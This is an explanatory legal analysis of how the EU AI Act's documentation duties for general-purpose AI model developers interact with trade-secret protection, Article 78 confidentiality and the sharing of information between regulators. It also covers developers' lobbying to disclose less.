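# Trade secrets and confidentiality in the EU AI Act's documentation duties for AI models

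## What model developers must document and what the law calls a trade secret

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a medical device. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many products.

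Companies that put these models on the EU market must document how they built and tested them, keep the documentation current, and share parts of it with regulators and business customers. They would normally keep much of this information private, because a rival could copy from it or an attacker could use it. The Act therefore pairs the duty to disclose with a duty of confidentiality. It takes its definition of a trade secret from the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016.

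### The parties

The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the company charges for the model and wherever it is based, so an American or Chinese laboratory that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as a French one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the definitions with the changes of July 2026 marked.

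A downstream firm builds someone else's model into its own AI system, such as a software company whose contract-review tool runs on an AI laboratory's language model. The firm may have its own duties under the Act, and it will struggle to meet them if it knows nothing about the model.

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, and the Act defines every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore legally holds any document that the AI Office receives.

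National authorities in the member states, chiefly the market surveillance authorities that police products already on sale, supervise AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restated that only the Commission enforces the rules on models. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose maker also made the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. Exceptions include products that already fall under EU product-safety legislation. This leaves national authorities mostly with downstream firms, and they are most likely to want a model's documentation when investigating one of those firms.

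### The regulator file and the downstream file

Both confidential flows of information start from a single provision, whose current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Article 53(1)(a) requires a developer to draw up technical documentation of the model, covering the training and testing process and the evaluation results. The developer has to provide it to the AI Office and the national authorities only "upon request". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents.

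Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to make a downstream file available to firms that intend to integrate the model. The file must contain at least the items in Annex XII, give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to comply with the Act. Under Article 53(1)(d), the developer must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The downstream duty applies "without prejudice to" the need to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The other confidential documentation duty, in Article 53(1)(a), has no such express reservation. Article 53(7) applies Article 78, the Act's general confidentiality rule, to both files.

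The table compares the two annexes and marks the items developers are likeliest to call secret.

| Item | Regulator file (Annex XI) | Downstream file (Annex XII) | Likely secrecy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use, release date, licence | Yes | Yes | |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | |
| Technical means of integration | Yes | Yes, plus software versions and maximum input and output size | |
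| Design choices, with rationale and assumptions | Yes | No | ● |
| Training methods | Yes | No | ● |
| Training data: type, provenance, curation | Yes | Yes | ● |
| Training data: quantity, how obtained and selected, checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Yes | No | ● |
| Computing power and training time | Yes | No | ● |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No | |
| Evaluation methods: criteria, metrics, method for identifying limitations | Models with systemic risk | No | ● |
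| Adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | Models with systemic risk | No | ● |

The marked rows mostly describe how a company developed its model. Annex XI requires the developer to document the reasons for key design choices as well as the choices themselves, and a competitor who read those reasons could learn which alternatives the developer had already tried and dropped. The energy row is unmarked, but it could also reveal sensitive information. Annex XI lets a developer who does not know the energy figure derive it from the computing resources, and a reader with some knowledge of the hardware could try to estimate those resources from the energy figure.

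Annex XI requires the contents of the regulator file "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the file on a small, low-risk model can be less detailed, whatever the size of the company. The last two rows, on evaluation methods and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), apply only to developers of models with systemic risk. These are models capable enough that their reach or foreseeable harms could significantly affect the EU market or society as a whole. Other developers must still provide evaluation *results*, because Article 53(1)(a) explicitly lists them, but not the full account of criteria and metrics.

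The downstream file is shorter but still includes sensitive information. Annex XII covers architecture, parameter count, data provenance and curation methods. A developer that treats any of these as secret has to rely on the trade-secret reservation, because it cannot argue that the legislators meant them for regulators alone. The division between the files may change, since Article 53(6) empowers the Commission to amend both annexes by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 supplies a form for the documentation, but the annexes set the legal minimum.

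### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare either file if they meet the conditions of Article 53(2). The licence must be free and open-source and must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and information on its architecture and use. These developers must still have a copyright policy, publish the training summary and cooperate with the authorities.

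The exemption stops at systemic risk. A developer whose open model falls in that class must prepare both files like anyone else.

None of the conditions requires a developer to publish its training data, filtering rules or training methods. A company can release its weights and keep these details secret, and if its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, it has no Annex XI file for the AI Office to request. Above the threshold, the company must document these details, so the problem of secrecy returns even though anyone can download the model.

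### What counts as a trade secret

The Act does not define a trade secret. Article 53 refers to "Union and national law", which in practice means *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the Trade Secrets Directive, and the national laws that carry it out. Article 2(1) of the Directive sets three conditions, and information must meet all of them:

- It is secret. People in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get at it, whether "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components".
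- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the operative text, clarify the definition. The information's value may be potential. Trivial information does not count, and neither do the skills employees gain through ordinary work. An engineer who changes employers can therefore keep using a general skill at cleaning data, but not the old employer's rule set. A trade secret gives weaker protection than a patent because it confers no exclusive right. A rival may discover the same information independently, or work it out by studying a product it lawfully possesses, unless a contract forbids it.

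Labelling information "confidential" does not establish that it meets the legal test for a trade secret. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) points out that courts usually decide this only later, in litigation between unequal parties, so a well-resourced company can use a doubtful claim to withhold information in the meantime. The paper also reports, from a survey of 2023 case law by the EU's intellectual property office, that courts in several member states routinely reject claims as broad as "all company information". The Directive does not list precision as a condition. Judges seem to have derived it from the requirement to take reasonable steps to keep information secret, since it is hard for a company to show that it protected information it cannot identify.

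Three kinds of training material show how the conditions work on a model developer's records.

If a developer trains on a large public archive of web pages, the archive fails the secrecy condition because the pages are readily accessible to anyone in the field. A rival who can download the archive gains nothing from seeing the developer's copy. Margoni and King reach this result for collections such as Common Crawl and LAION-5B, and they argue that even curated versions often remain too diffuse to qualify as trade secrets. That last argument may go a little too far. The Directive protects a "precise configuration" of components, which could cover an exact mixture of public sources in proportions the developer found by costly experiment, provided the developer claims the mixture rather than the crawl as its secret.

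**The rules for filtering the crawl** are a much better candidate for trade secret protection than the data. Instructions for which pages to keep and how heavily to weight them can be unknown outside the company, can save a competitor months of trial and error, and can be restricted to a small team. Margoni and King agree that this "recipe" fits the definition more naturally than the data does. They are reassured that the Commission's template for the public summary does not require it, and they doubt that anyone could reconstruct it from a list of datasets, because many different filters could yield similar collections. However, the confidential files required by Annexes XI and XII must both cover curation methods, the material with the strongest claim to be a trade secret. Annex XI lists examples of these methods "(e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)" and also covers how the developer obtained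 and selected its data.

**A licensed set of expert annotations**, such as medical images that radiologists have labelled and a specialist supplier licenses to a developer, can qualify as a trade secret if the supplier has kept it confidential, limited access to it and bound its customers by contract. It probably does not qualify if the supplier sells it to anyone without conditions. The Directive treats whoever lawfully controls the information as the holder of the secret, and that may well be the supplier rather than the developer. The supplier's identity and the terms of the deal can be sensitive separately, and the recitals mention information on customers and suppliers as something businesses protect as trade secrets.

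Information that fails the test may still be protected. The Act covers "confidential business information or trade secrets" but does not define the first phrase. Margoni and King would limit it to information that meets the Directive's three conditions, because otherwise a developer could claim that any dataset or workflow was confidential. Their concern about overclaiming is sound, but their reading makes the phrase redundant, and a court could reasonably give it a wider meaning.

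### Disclosure the law requires, and the exceptions

The Directive protects trade secrets only against unlawful acquisition, use and disclosure. Two separate provisions place some conduct outside that protection, and commentators often conflate them.

Under Article 3(2), acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that Union or national law requires or allows it. Article 1(2)(b) also preserves any rule that requires holders to disclose information to authorities in the public interest. The AI Act requires a developer to hand over its regulator file on request, so the AI Office acquires the contents lawfully.

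A developer can disclose its own secrets freely, so this rule matters mainly for secrets it has received from others, such as the licensed annotations. A developer who described them to a regulator might break a promise of confidentiality to the supplier, and Article 4(3) of the Directive makes disclosure in breach of such a promise unlawful. Because the AI Act requires the disclosure, Article 3(2) makes it lawful, but only for the purposes of trade-secret law. The Directive does not change contract law, so a careful developer would still write an exception for regulators into the licence.

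Article 5 works differently. It assumes that a holder has gone to court over a disclosure, and it obliges member states to ensure that the court dismisses the claim in four situations:

- the person was exercising freedom of expression and information, which includes the freedom of the press;
- the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest;
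- a worker told workers' representatives something they needed for their legitimate functions;
- the person acted to protect a legitimate interest that Union or national law recognises.

An engineer might tell a journalist that her employer falsified the evaluation results in its file for the regulator. If the employer sues, she can invoke the exception for revealing wrongdoing, even though no law required her to disclose it. A colleague who posts the company's filtering rules online because other researchers would find them useful has no such defence, or at best a weak one.

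Margoni and King describe Article 5 of the Directive as covering disclosure "where required by Union law", which is actually covered by Article 3(2). The error matters for the AI Act because the confidentiality rule in Article 78 makes an exception for "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Directive and does not mention Article 3(2). Readers who conflate the two articles will conclude that Article 78 allows disclosure whenever another law permits it. The text supports a narrower reading, in which an authority that wants to pass on a secret because another statute allows it must rely on that statute for the power to do so.

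The fourth situation in Article 5 is the hardest to define. A copyright holder who wants to know whether a developer used her novels has an interest that EU law recognises, but Article 5 only provides a defence against a lawsuit and does not entitle her to demand the developer's documentation.

### Why a confidential handover does not destroy a secret

Under the Directive, information can remain a trade secret after it leaves the company, because secrecy depends on who can access it. If a developer gives a description of its filtering rules to an official who is legally bound to keep it confidential, the description does not become generally known or readily accessible among people who build models, and the developer is still taking reasonable steps to protect it. Recital 18 expressly states that public authorities remain bound by their confidentiality duties when they acquire information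 lawfully. If an authority leaks the document, the disclosure is unlawful and the developer can go to court over it.

Once anyone in the field can read the filtering rules, they are no longer secret and lose trade secret protection against everyone. Recital 26 of the Trade Secrets Directive acknowledges that the holder cannot return to its position before the loss. Under Recital 27, a lasting order against using the information should not be enforceable if that information became public for reasons that cannot be attributed to the defendant. A competitor who had no part in a leak could therefore keep using what it has read, though the developer might recover damages from the person responsible.

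The downstream file falls between these cases, because it may go to hundreds of firms, some of them competitors. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable steps to keep the file secret if it sends it only to customers who have signed confidentiality terms, but it gives up any trade secret claim to the file's contents if it posts them on an open website.

### When the rules began to apply

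The documentation duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported at the time.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they include requesting information, requesting access to a model to evaluate it, imposing fines and having a model withdrawn from the market. Until then, the AI Office used what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers them, and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

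The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came just before that second date. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems and reorganised supervision, but it did not change Article 53, Article 78 or either annex, so developers' documentation duties remain as the legislators settled them in 2024.

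Article 78 itself began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the Act's timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The timetable lists Article 78 and Chapter V among the provisions that apply early, and delays only Article 101, on fines for model developers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* gives the same date. A banner on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives 2 August 2026, apparently repeating the Act's general starting date without the exception for Article 78. Under the 2025 date, the Act's confidentiality rule already covered whatever developers gave the AI Office during that first year of dialogues.

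## What Article 78 allows authorities to see, keep and pass on

Article 78 governs what an authority may do with a developer's documents once it holds them. The July 2026 amendments did not change its five paragraphs. The list of changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) skips from Article 77 to Article 95. The legislators wrote the article mainly for AI systems and extended it to models by cross-reference, so parts of its wording fit models badly.

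### Who has to keep the information confidential

Article 78(1), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, which check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. It also binds "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". That phrase is wide enough to cover an outside expert who tests a model for the AI Office, or a contractor who runs the Office's document server. It is less clear whether it covers a downstream firm.

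All of them must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work, so as to protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

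Only the first item is meant to protect the developer. The others mostly protect the authorities and the public, so the AI Office can rely on Article 78 to keep an investigation confidential. It could also withhold details of a dangerous capability on security grounds, even if they are not a trade secret. Recital 167, which appears beside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities.

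Article 78(1) leaves officials free to read a developer's filtering rules, discuss them with colleagues on the case and base a decision on them. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement "qualified transparency", an idea it takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Expert bodies get full access to a technology to examine it for the public, but must keep what they learn confidential. The paper studies high-risk systems, but Article 78 applies the same arrangement to models.

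Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes confidential disclosure to authorities similarly, but cites Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive as the source of the regulators' secure procedures. Article 9 concerns courts that hear trade-secret cases. The regulator's duty to keep AI documentation confidential comes from Article 78, which sets no penalty for a breach. A developer whose file leaked from a national authority would have to seek a remedy under other EU law or that country's law.

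### How model documentation comes under Article 78

Article 53(7) applies Article 78 to both files and to anything else obtained under Article 53, including trade secrets. Article 55(3) does the same for information obtained under Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. An incident report may have to explain exactly how a safeguard failed, which would interest both competitors and attackers.

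Article 78(1) also covers information the Commission obtains by other routes, such as an information request under Article 91 or its own evaluation of a model under Article 92. Neither cross-reference mentions these routes, but Article 78(1) applies to whatever the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks. This matters most for evaluations, which can reveal much more than a file. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for these cases, allows the Commission to demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

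### What the EU Treaty adds for officials

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials and other staff to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, such as information about companies, their business relations and their cost components. The duty applies to each official personally, even after they leave, so an AI Office engineer who has read a provider's filtering rules may not disclose them to a rival laboratory that later hires her.

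The Treaty duty does not depend on the Trade Secrets Directive's three conditions, so it could cover the price a developer paid for a licensed dataset even if the developer had been careless about keeping the figure secret. Because the Treaty outranks the AI Act, an exception in the Act cannot narrow the duty.

Article 339 does not cover national officials, who are bound by their own countries' rules on official secrecy. Outside experts are not EU staff either, but when the Commission appoints them to evaluate models, its implementing regulation requires them to comply with Article 339 and the limits in Article 78(2). The Commission must assess an expert's information security before the appointment and may end the appointment if the expert fails to keep the information safe.

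### Only what is strictly necessary, and only while it is needed

Under Article 78(2), an authority may request only data that it strictly needs both to assess the risk from AI systems and to exercise its powers. For models, the sensible reading is that the data must be strictly necessary for exercising one of the AI Office's powers. Applying the risk condition literally could block requests about models, because a model is not an AI system. That would conflict with Article 53, which requires developers to keep documentation on the model for the AI Office to request.

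The limit still restricts what officials can ask for. If they are checking whether a developer screened its data for illegal content, they can ask how the screening works, but they would struggle to justify asking what share of the data was mathematics.

The Code of Practice repeats the limit in more detail. According to the introductory note in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office's requests will state their legal basis and purpose, and will cover only items from the Code's documentation form that are strictly necessary for the authority's tasks "at the time of the request". This timing condition should stop the AI Office from collecting complete files in case they prove useful later.

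The promise has an uncertain legal status because the Code consists of commitments by developers, while this passage describes how the AI Office will behave. A developer objecting to a request would do better to cite Article 78(2), along with Article 91, which requires a formal information request to state its legal basis and purpose. The restriction to items on the form is also weaker than it appears, because Measure 1.2 of the Code, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), commits signatories to supply "any additional information" that the AI Office or a national authority needs for its tasks.

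Under IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office gets more precise figures than national authorities do. It gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. For training computation, the AI Office again gets two significant figures and national authorities get the order of magnitude.

Article 78(2) requires authorities to protect the data they obtain with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", but doesn't specify a standard. They must also delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

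The deletion duty has no fixed date, and the Commission could often justify keeping a file for years. Under its implementing regulation, it has five years to fine a developer, starting on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, the day it stops. Each request for documentation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court. An official could argue that the file remains necessary as evidence throughout that period. The argument is weaker for signatories of the Code, who must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, because the AI Office could delete its copy and request another.

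Article 78(2) also does not expressly forbid an authority to use the data for a second purpose in the meantime. The July 2026 amendments added such a ban in Article 75a(8), which appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The AI Office may use information "only for the purpose of this Regulation", but this limit covers only what it collects under Article 75a, which gives it new powers over AI systems. A developer who feared that the Commission's competition officials would read its model file would have to argue from strict necessity and professional secrecy instead.

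### Exchange between authorities in the EU

Article 78(3) covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Anyone who wants to disclose this information must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the body that uses the AI system. Neither can veto the disclosure, and the developer has no right to be consulted. The requirement applies only to certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, and only where disclosure would endanger public and national security. For a model inside an ordinary recruitment tool, paragraph 3 therefore adds nothing to the general duty in paragraph 1.

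The same paragraph gives much stronger protection to police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop such systems themselves. Their technical documentation stays on their own premises, and only inspectors with the required security clearance may see it or a copy of it. The legislators could have let private developers of models keep their documents on site for inspection too, but they gave them no such right.

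The 2026 amendments also changed how public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, get information. Under the amended Article 77, they ask the market surveillance authority for information it holds under the Act, and the authority must grant access where they need it for their mandates. The authority may have to request the information from the company first. Article 77(4) applies Article 78 to everything these bodies receive. Article 77 makes no exception for information about a model, so a developer's secret could reach an agency the developer has never dealt with.

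Under Article 78(4), the first three paragraphs do not affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. They also do not affect anyone's duty to provide information under national criminal law, so a prosecutor with power to demand a document can still demand it. Paragraph 4 preserves these powers but does not create any. Most warnings would not need to reveal a trade secret. For example, an authority can tell hospitals that a diagnostic tool misreads children's scans without explaining how the developer filtered its training data.

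### Exchange with regulators outside the EU

Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements. The recipient must be a regulatory authority, so a foreign industry ministry or state-owned laboratory would not normally qualify. The Commission or member state must also have concluded a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement with that authority that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

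The paragraph does not define "adequate" or name anyone to judge it in advance. It also does not require the sender to notify the developer or obtain its consent. An American laboratory could therefore give a document to the AI Office in Brussels and later find that a regulator in a third country had read it. Whether that is alarming depends on the arrangement. The conditions do limit sharing, however, since a foreign regulator's assurance that it will be careful would not amount to a concluded arrangement.

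### The exception for cases under Article 5

Article 78(1)(a) protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. Those cases are the defences for free expression, revealing wrongdoing, informing workers' representatives and protecting a legitimate interest. The wording of this exception can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, the exception only keeps the AI Act consistent with the Trade Secrets Directive and gives an authority no power to publish anything. If a court would dismiss a trade-secret claim against a person under Article 5 of the directive, that person has not breached Article 78(1)(a) of the AI Act either.

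On the broad reading, information that falls within an Article 5 case loses its protection under Article 78(1)(a), and an authority holding it may pass it on. How much could be disclosed would then depend largely on the defence for legitimate interests, because EU and national law recognise many such interests.

| Disclosure | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority's contractor shows a journalist proof that a developer falsified evaluation results | No breach of Article 78(1)(a), but rules on investigations and official secrecy may still forbid it | The same |
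| An AI Office official does the same | No breach of Article 78(1)(a), but Article 339 of the Treaty still applies | The same |
| An authority publishes filtering rules to show that a developer knowingly kept illegal material | Only if another law gives it the power | Allowed, unless another protected interest stands in the way |
| An authority sends a novelist the list of sources for a model that may have used her books | Only if another law gives it the power | Allowed if her interest counts as legitimate |

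The readings give the same result for individual whistleblowers and differ over what an authority may do as an institution.

The best argument for the broad reading is that Article 78 is addressed chiefly to authorities, so an exception that gave them no new freedom would seem pointless. *Transparent AI?* (Mylly, 2023) gives the broad reading some indirect support. Mylly argued that trade secrets may obstruct access less than the confidentiality provisions suggest, though she was writing about the rules for high-risk systems in the Council's draft of December 2022. She also relied partly on separate laws on public access to documents, which an authority can apply under the narrow reading too.

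The narrow reading fits the text better. Article 5 of the Directive provides defences, and a defence to a claim is different from a power to publish. The exception still has a purpose on this reading, because Article 78 binds outside experts, contractors and the staff of notified bodies, who could all face claims personally. It also appears only in point (a), so it does not affect the protection of investigations, security and court proceedings. The broad reading would undermine the bargain Söderlund describes, since developers would have less reason to be open with a regulator that could publish their secrets whenever it found a legitimate interest. None of the sources discussed here reports a court being asked to choose between the two readings, so an authority that relied on the broad one would be taking a legal risk.

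Article 78 will not usually bind a whistleblower inside a developer's own company, because she is not applying the Act merely by working there. She can therefore rely directly on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. Article 87 of the Act also applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements. A report that meets that directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

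### How a national authority gets information it cannot obtain itself

Under the Code, national authorities request the regulator file through the AI Office, although Article 53(1)(a) appears to let them ask the developer directly. Signatories commit to answering the AI Office, whether it is asking for itself or on behalf of a national authority. A developer that has not signed the Code cannot rely on this arrangement to refuse a national authority's direct request.

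Article 75(3) applies when a market surveillance authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information, which presumably means asking the downstream firm and probably the developer as well. It may then send the AI Office a reasoned request, by which access to the information "shall be enforced".

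The AI Office must supply the information without delay, and within 30 days at the latest. It only has to supply what it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act, so it filters what up to 27 national administrations receive from the developer's file. Article 78 then requires the authority to protect what it receives.

The AI Office can easily meet the 30-day deadline if it already has the document. If it must first get the document from the developer, it has to write a request, allow time for an answer and pick out the relevant parts within the same 30 days. Article 75(3) does not extend the deadline if the developer replies late or disputes the request.

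The 2026 amendments did not change this procedure. Paragraph 3 of Article 75 is the same in *EU AI Act*, an online copy of the law with the older text, and in Osborne Clarke's updated version. The amendments did add a separate procedure, in Article 75(2a), that is easy to confuse with this one. It lets a national authority ask the AI Office to investigate a system that the Office supervises, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will.

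The amendments affect the 30-day route indirectly, by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Until then, national authorities will have few high-risk investigations in which to use Article 75(3).

### An example: one developer's data filter

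Suppose that in 2028 a company uses another developer's language model to build and sell a tool that ranks job applications. A national authority suspects that the tool marks down people who write in a second language. The model's developer had used a scoring program to remove badly written pages from its training data, and the authority wants to know whether this also removed most of the writing by second-language speakers.

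The developer has signed the Code, so its documentation includes a general description of how it cleaned its data, for which the form recommends 300 words, and a shorter account of its measures against bias. These might mention the scoring program without giving the criteria or the cut-off score. The AI Office can demand those details under Article 91, stating its legal basis and purpose, but only if they are strictly necessary for its task (Article 78(2)). Officials may then read and use them, subject to Article 78(1) and their personal duty under Article 339, and must store them securely.

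The national authority first asks the company that sells the tool. That company has the general description of data cleaning, because the form marks it for downstream firms as well as authorities, but not the cut-off score. The developer refers the authority to the AI Office. The authority then sends the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3), explaining what it has tried and why it cannot finish without the details. Within 30 days the AI Office sends the criteria and the cut-off score, but leaves out the developer's separate rules for filtering computer code, which are irrelevant to the case. The authority may use the details in its investigation and, if an equality body needs them for its mandate, must give that body access under Article 77. Both must delete the details when they no longer need them, which could be after the last appeal.

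A regulator outside the EU is investigating the same tool and asks the national authority for help. Article 78(5) permits the member state to share the details if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with that regulator and the exchange complies with the relevant international and trade agreements. Sharing must also be necessary. If the foreign regulator only wants to know whether the filter removed second-language writing, a short answer would be enough, and sending the cut-off score would be hard to justify.

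Article 78 does not require the national authority to ask the AI Office before it sends anything. The consultation rule in paragraph 3 covers only security cases, and even then it protects the national authority that supplied the information, not the AI Office. Once the details leave the EU, the foreign regulator's obligations come from the arrangement and its own country's law. A developer would therefore want the arrangement to cover court orders, freedom-of-information requests and onward sharing with other agencies.

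## The developers' case for disclosing less

The large developers argue that the EU wants too much detail about their models, though they don't ask to be excused from documenting them. They say every extra detail becomes a risk once it leaves the company, despite the confidentiality duties that Article 78 places on recipients. They first made this case while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, which was finished in July 2025, and made it again in April 2026, when the Commission consulted on its rules for examining models directly. Both texts changed before they became final, so an objection to a draft may apply less strongly to the rules now in force.

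### What the companies asked for

Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code. Its blog post *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* also warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could discourage the development and deployment of models in Europe, but did not specify which requirements. The warning is more plausible for deployment than for development, because a company can avoid the Act's duties by not releasing a model in Europe, but not by moving its laboratory elsewhere.

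The companies were more specific in their lobbying papers. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025) presents the shared view of several unnamed model developers. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the federal digital ministry in February 2025, according to the entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) in the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament.

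The paper says four things the draft asked for are, or are likely to include, trade secrets: the model's parameters, the ways its architecture departs from standard practice, "each step or stage" of training, and the test procedures and results. It proposes size bands instead of exact parameter counts, and a general statement about testing instead of a description of every test and result.

Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry two papers in February and April 2025, which appear in the Bundestag lobby register's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asks for ranges instead of exact counts of training data, and for the removal of questions about how a developer makes synthetic data (training material that a model generates). It would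 also replace the question about unusual architecture with one about how architectural choices affect the model's behaviour. This is a clever proposal because it shifts the question towards behaviour, which is mostly what a regulator cares about, and away from the design details that mostly interest a rival.

The final documentation form, in the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), addressed several of these objections.

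| What the companies objected to | What the final form asks for | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of parameters | The number, to at least two significant figures | AI Office |
| | A size range | National authorities, downstream firms |
| Departures from standard architecture | A general description, about 20 words | All three |
| "Each step or stage" of training | A general description of the main steps, about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
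| Computing power needed to run the model | A benchmarked figure, to at least two significant figures | AI Office, national authorities |

The developers got nearly everything they wanted on architecture. The form's example of an answer is "a transformer architecture", which describes most language models and reveals nothing confidential. But the form still includes the computing power needed to run the model, which Microsoft had wanted removed because the Act mentions only the computing power used in development. Signatories may also have to go beyond the form's short answers, because they have promised to supply further information that the AI Office needs.

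Several of these papers repeat one coordinated argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the papers are weaker as independent testimony than their number suggests. Microsoft's February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, shares a whole sentence about "overly detailed technical documentation expectations" with the joint paper. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found the same kind of overlap in the passages on discrimination in Google's and Microsoft's papers. It also reported that model developers had dedicated workshops with the people drafting the Code, from which some 350 other organisations were excluded.

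Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, but its public reasons had little to do with secrecy. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that he said exceed the Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). In February he had already called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of hurdles for Western open-source models (Agence Europe, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). Elon Musk's company xAI made similar comments, calling parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright provisions over-reach (The Decoder, 2025, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Neither company's objection is good evidence that the documentation form exposes trade secrets.

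The trade associations disagreed about the final Code. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, still called the burden disproportionate, according to Agence Europe. BSA, a software industry association, was more open to the improvements, apparently including those on trade secrets.

### The competitive argument

A developer improves its models largely by trial and error. It tries many data mixtures and training methods, pays for the computing power each time, and keeps what works. The finding may fit on a page, and a rival who reads it can skip the failed attempts and pay only for the successful run.

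Patents offer developers limited protection. Maienza (2025), in *Trade Secrets In The AI Era*, an article from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that a company's competitive edge often lies in how it trained a system rather than in the system's source code. Patents on AI can fail because the law excludes the subject matter or the invention lacks a technical effect. Developers therefore rely on secrecy, sometimes with no other protection if their training methods leak.

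These premises are reasonable, although the companies' papers do not estimate the cost of finding or copying a recipe. The argument also depends on the page being able to reach a rival, and the companies' claims about how that would happen vary in quality.

The downstream file is the most obvious route for trade secrets to reach competitors, since some of the firms that receive it may be developing their own models. The final form addresses much of this risk because, like Annex XII, it leaves the training process out of what those firms receive.

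Outside experts could also leak trade secrets. CCIA Europe (2026) pointed out that the Commission's draft rules on model evaluations would let one expert examine several competing developers in turn. An expert who has seen how one laboratory solved a problem may pass on the idea without noticing when advising the next. The association also wanted developers to be able to object formally to an expert, since they may know of ties to a competitor that the Commission has missed.

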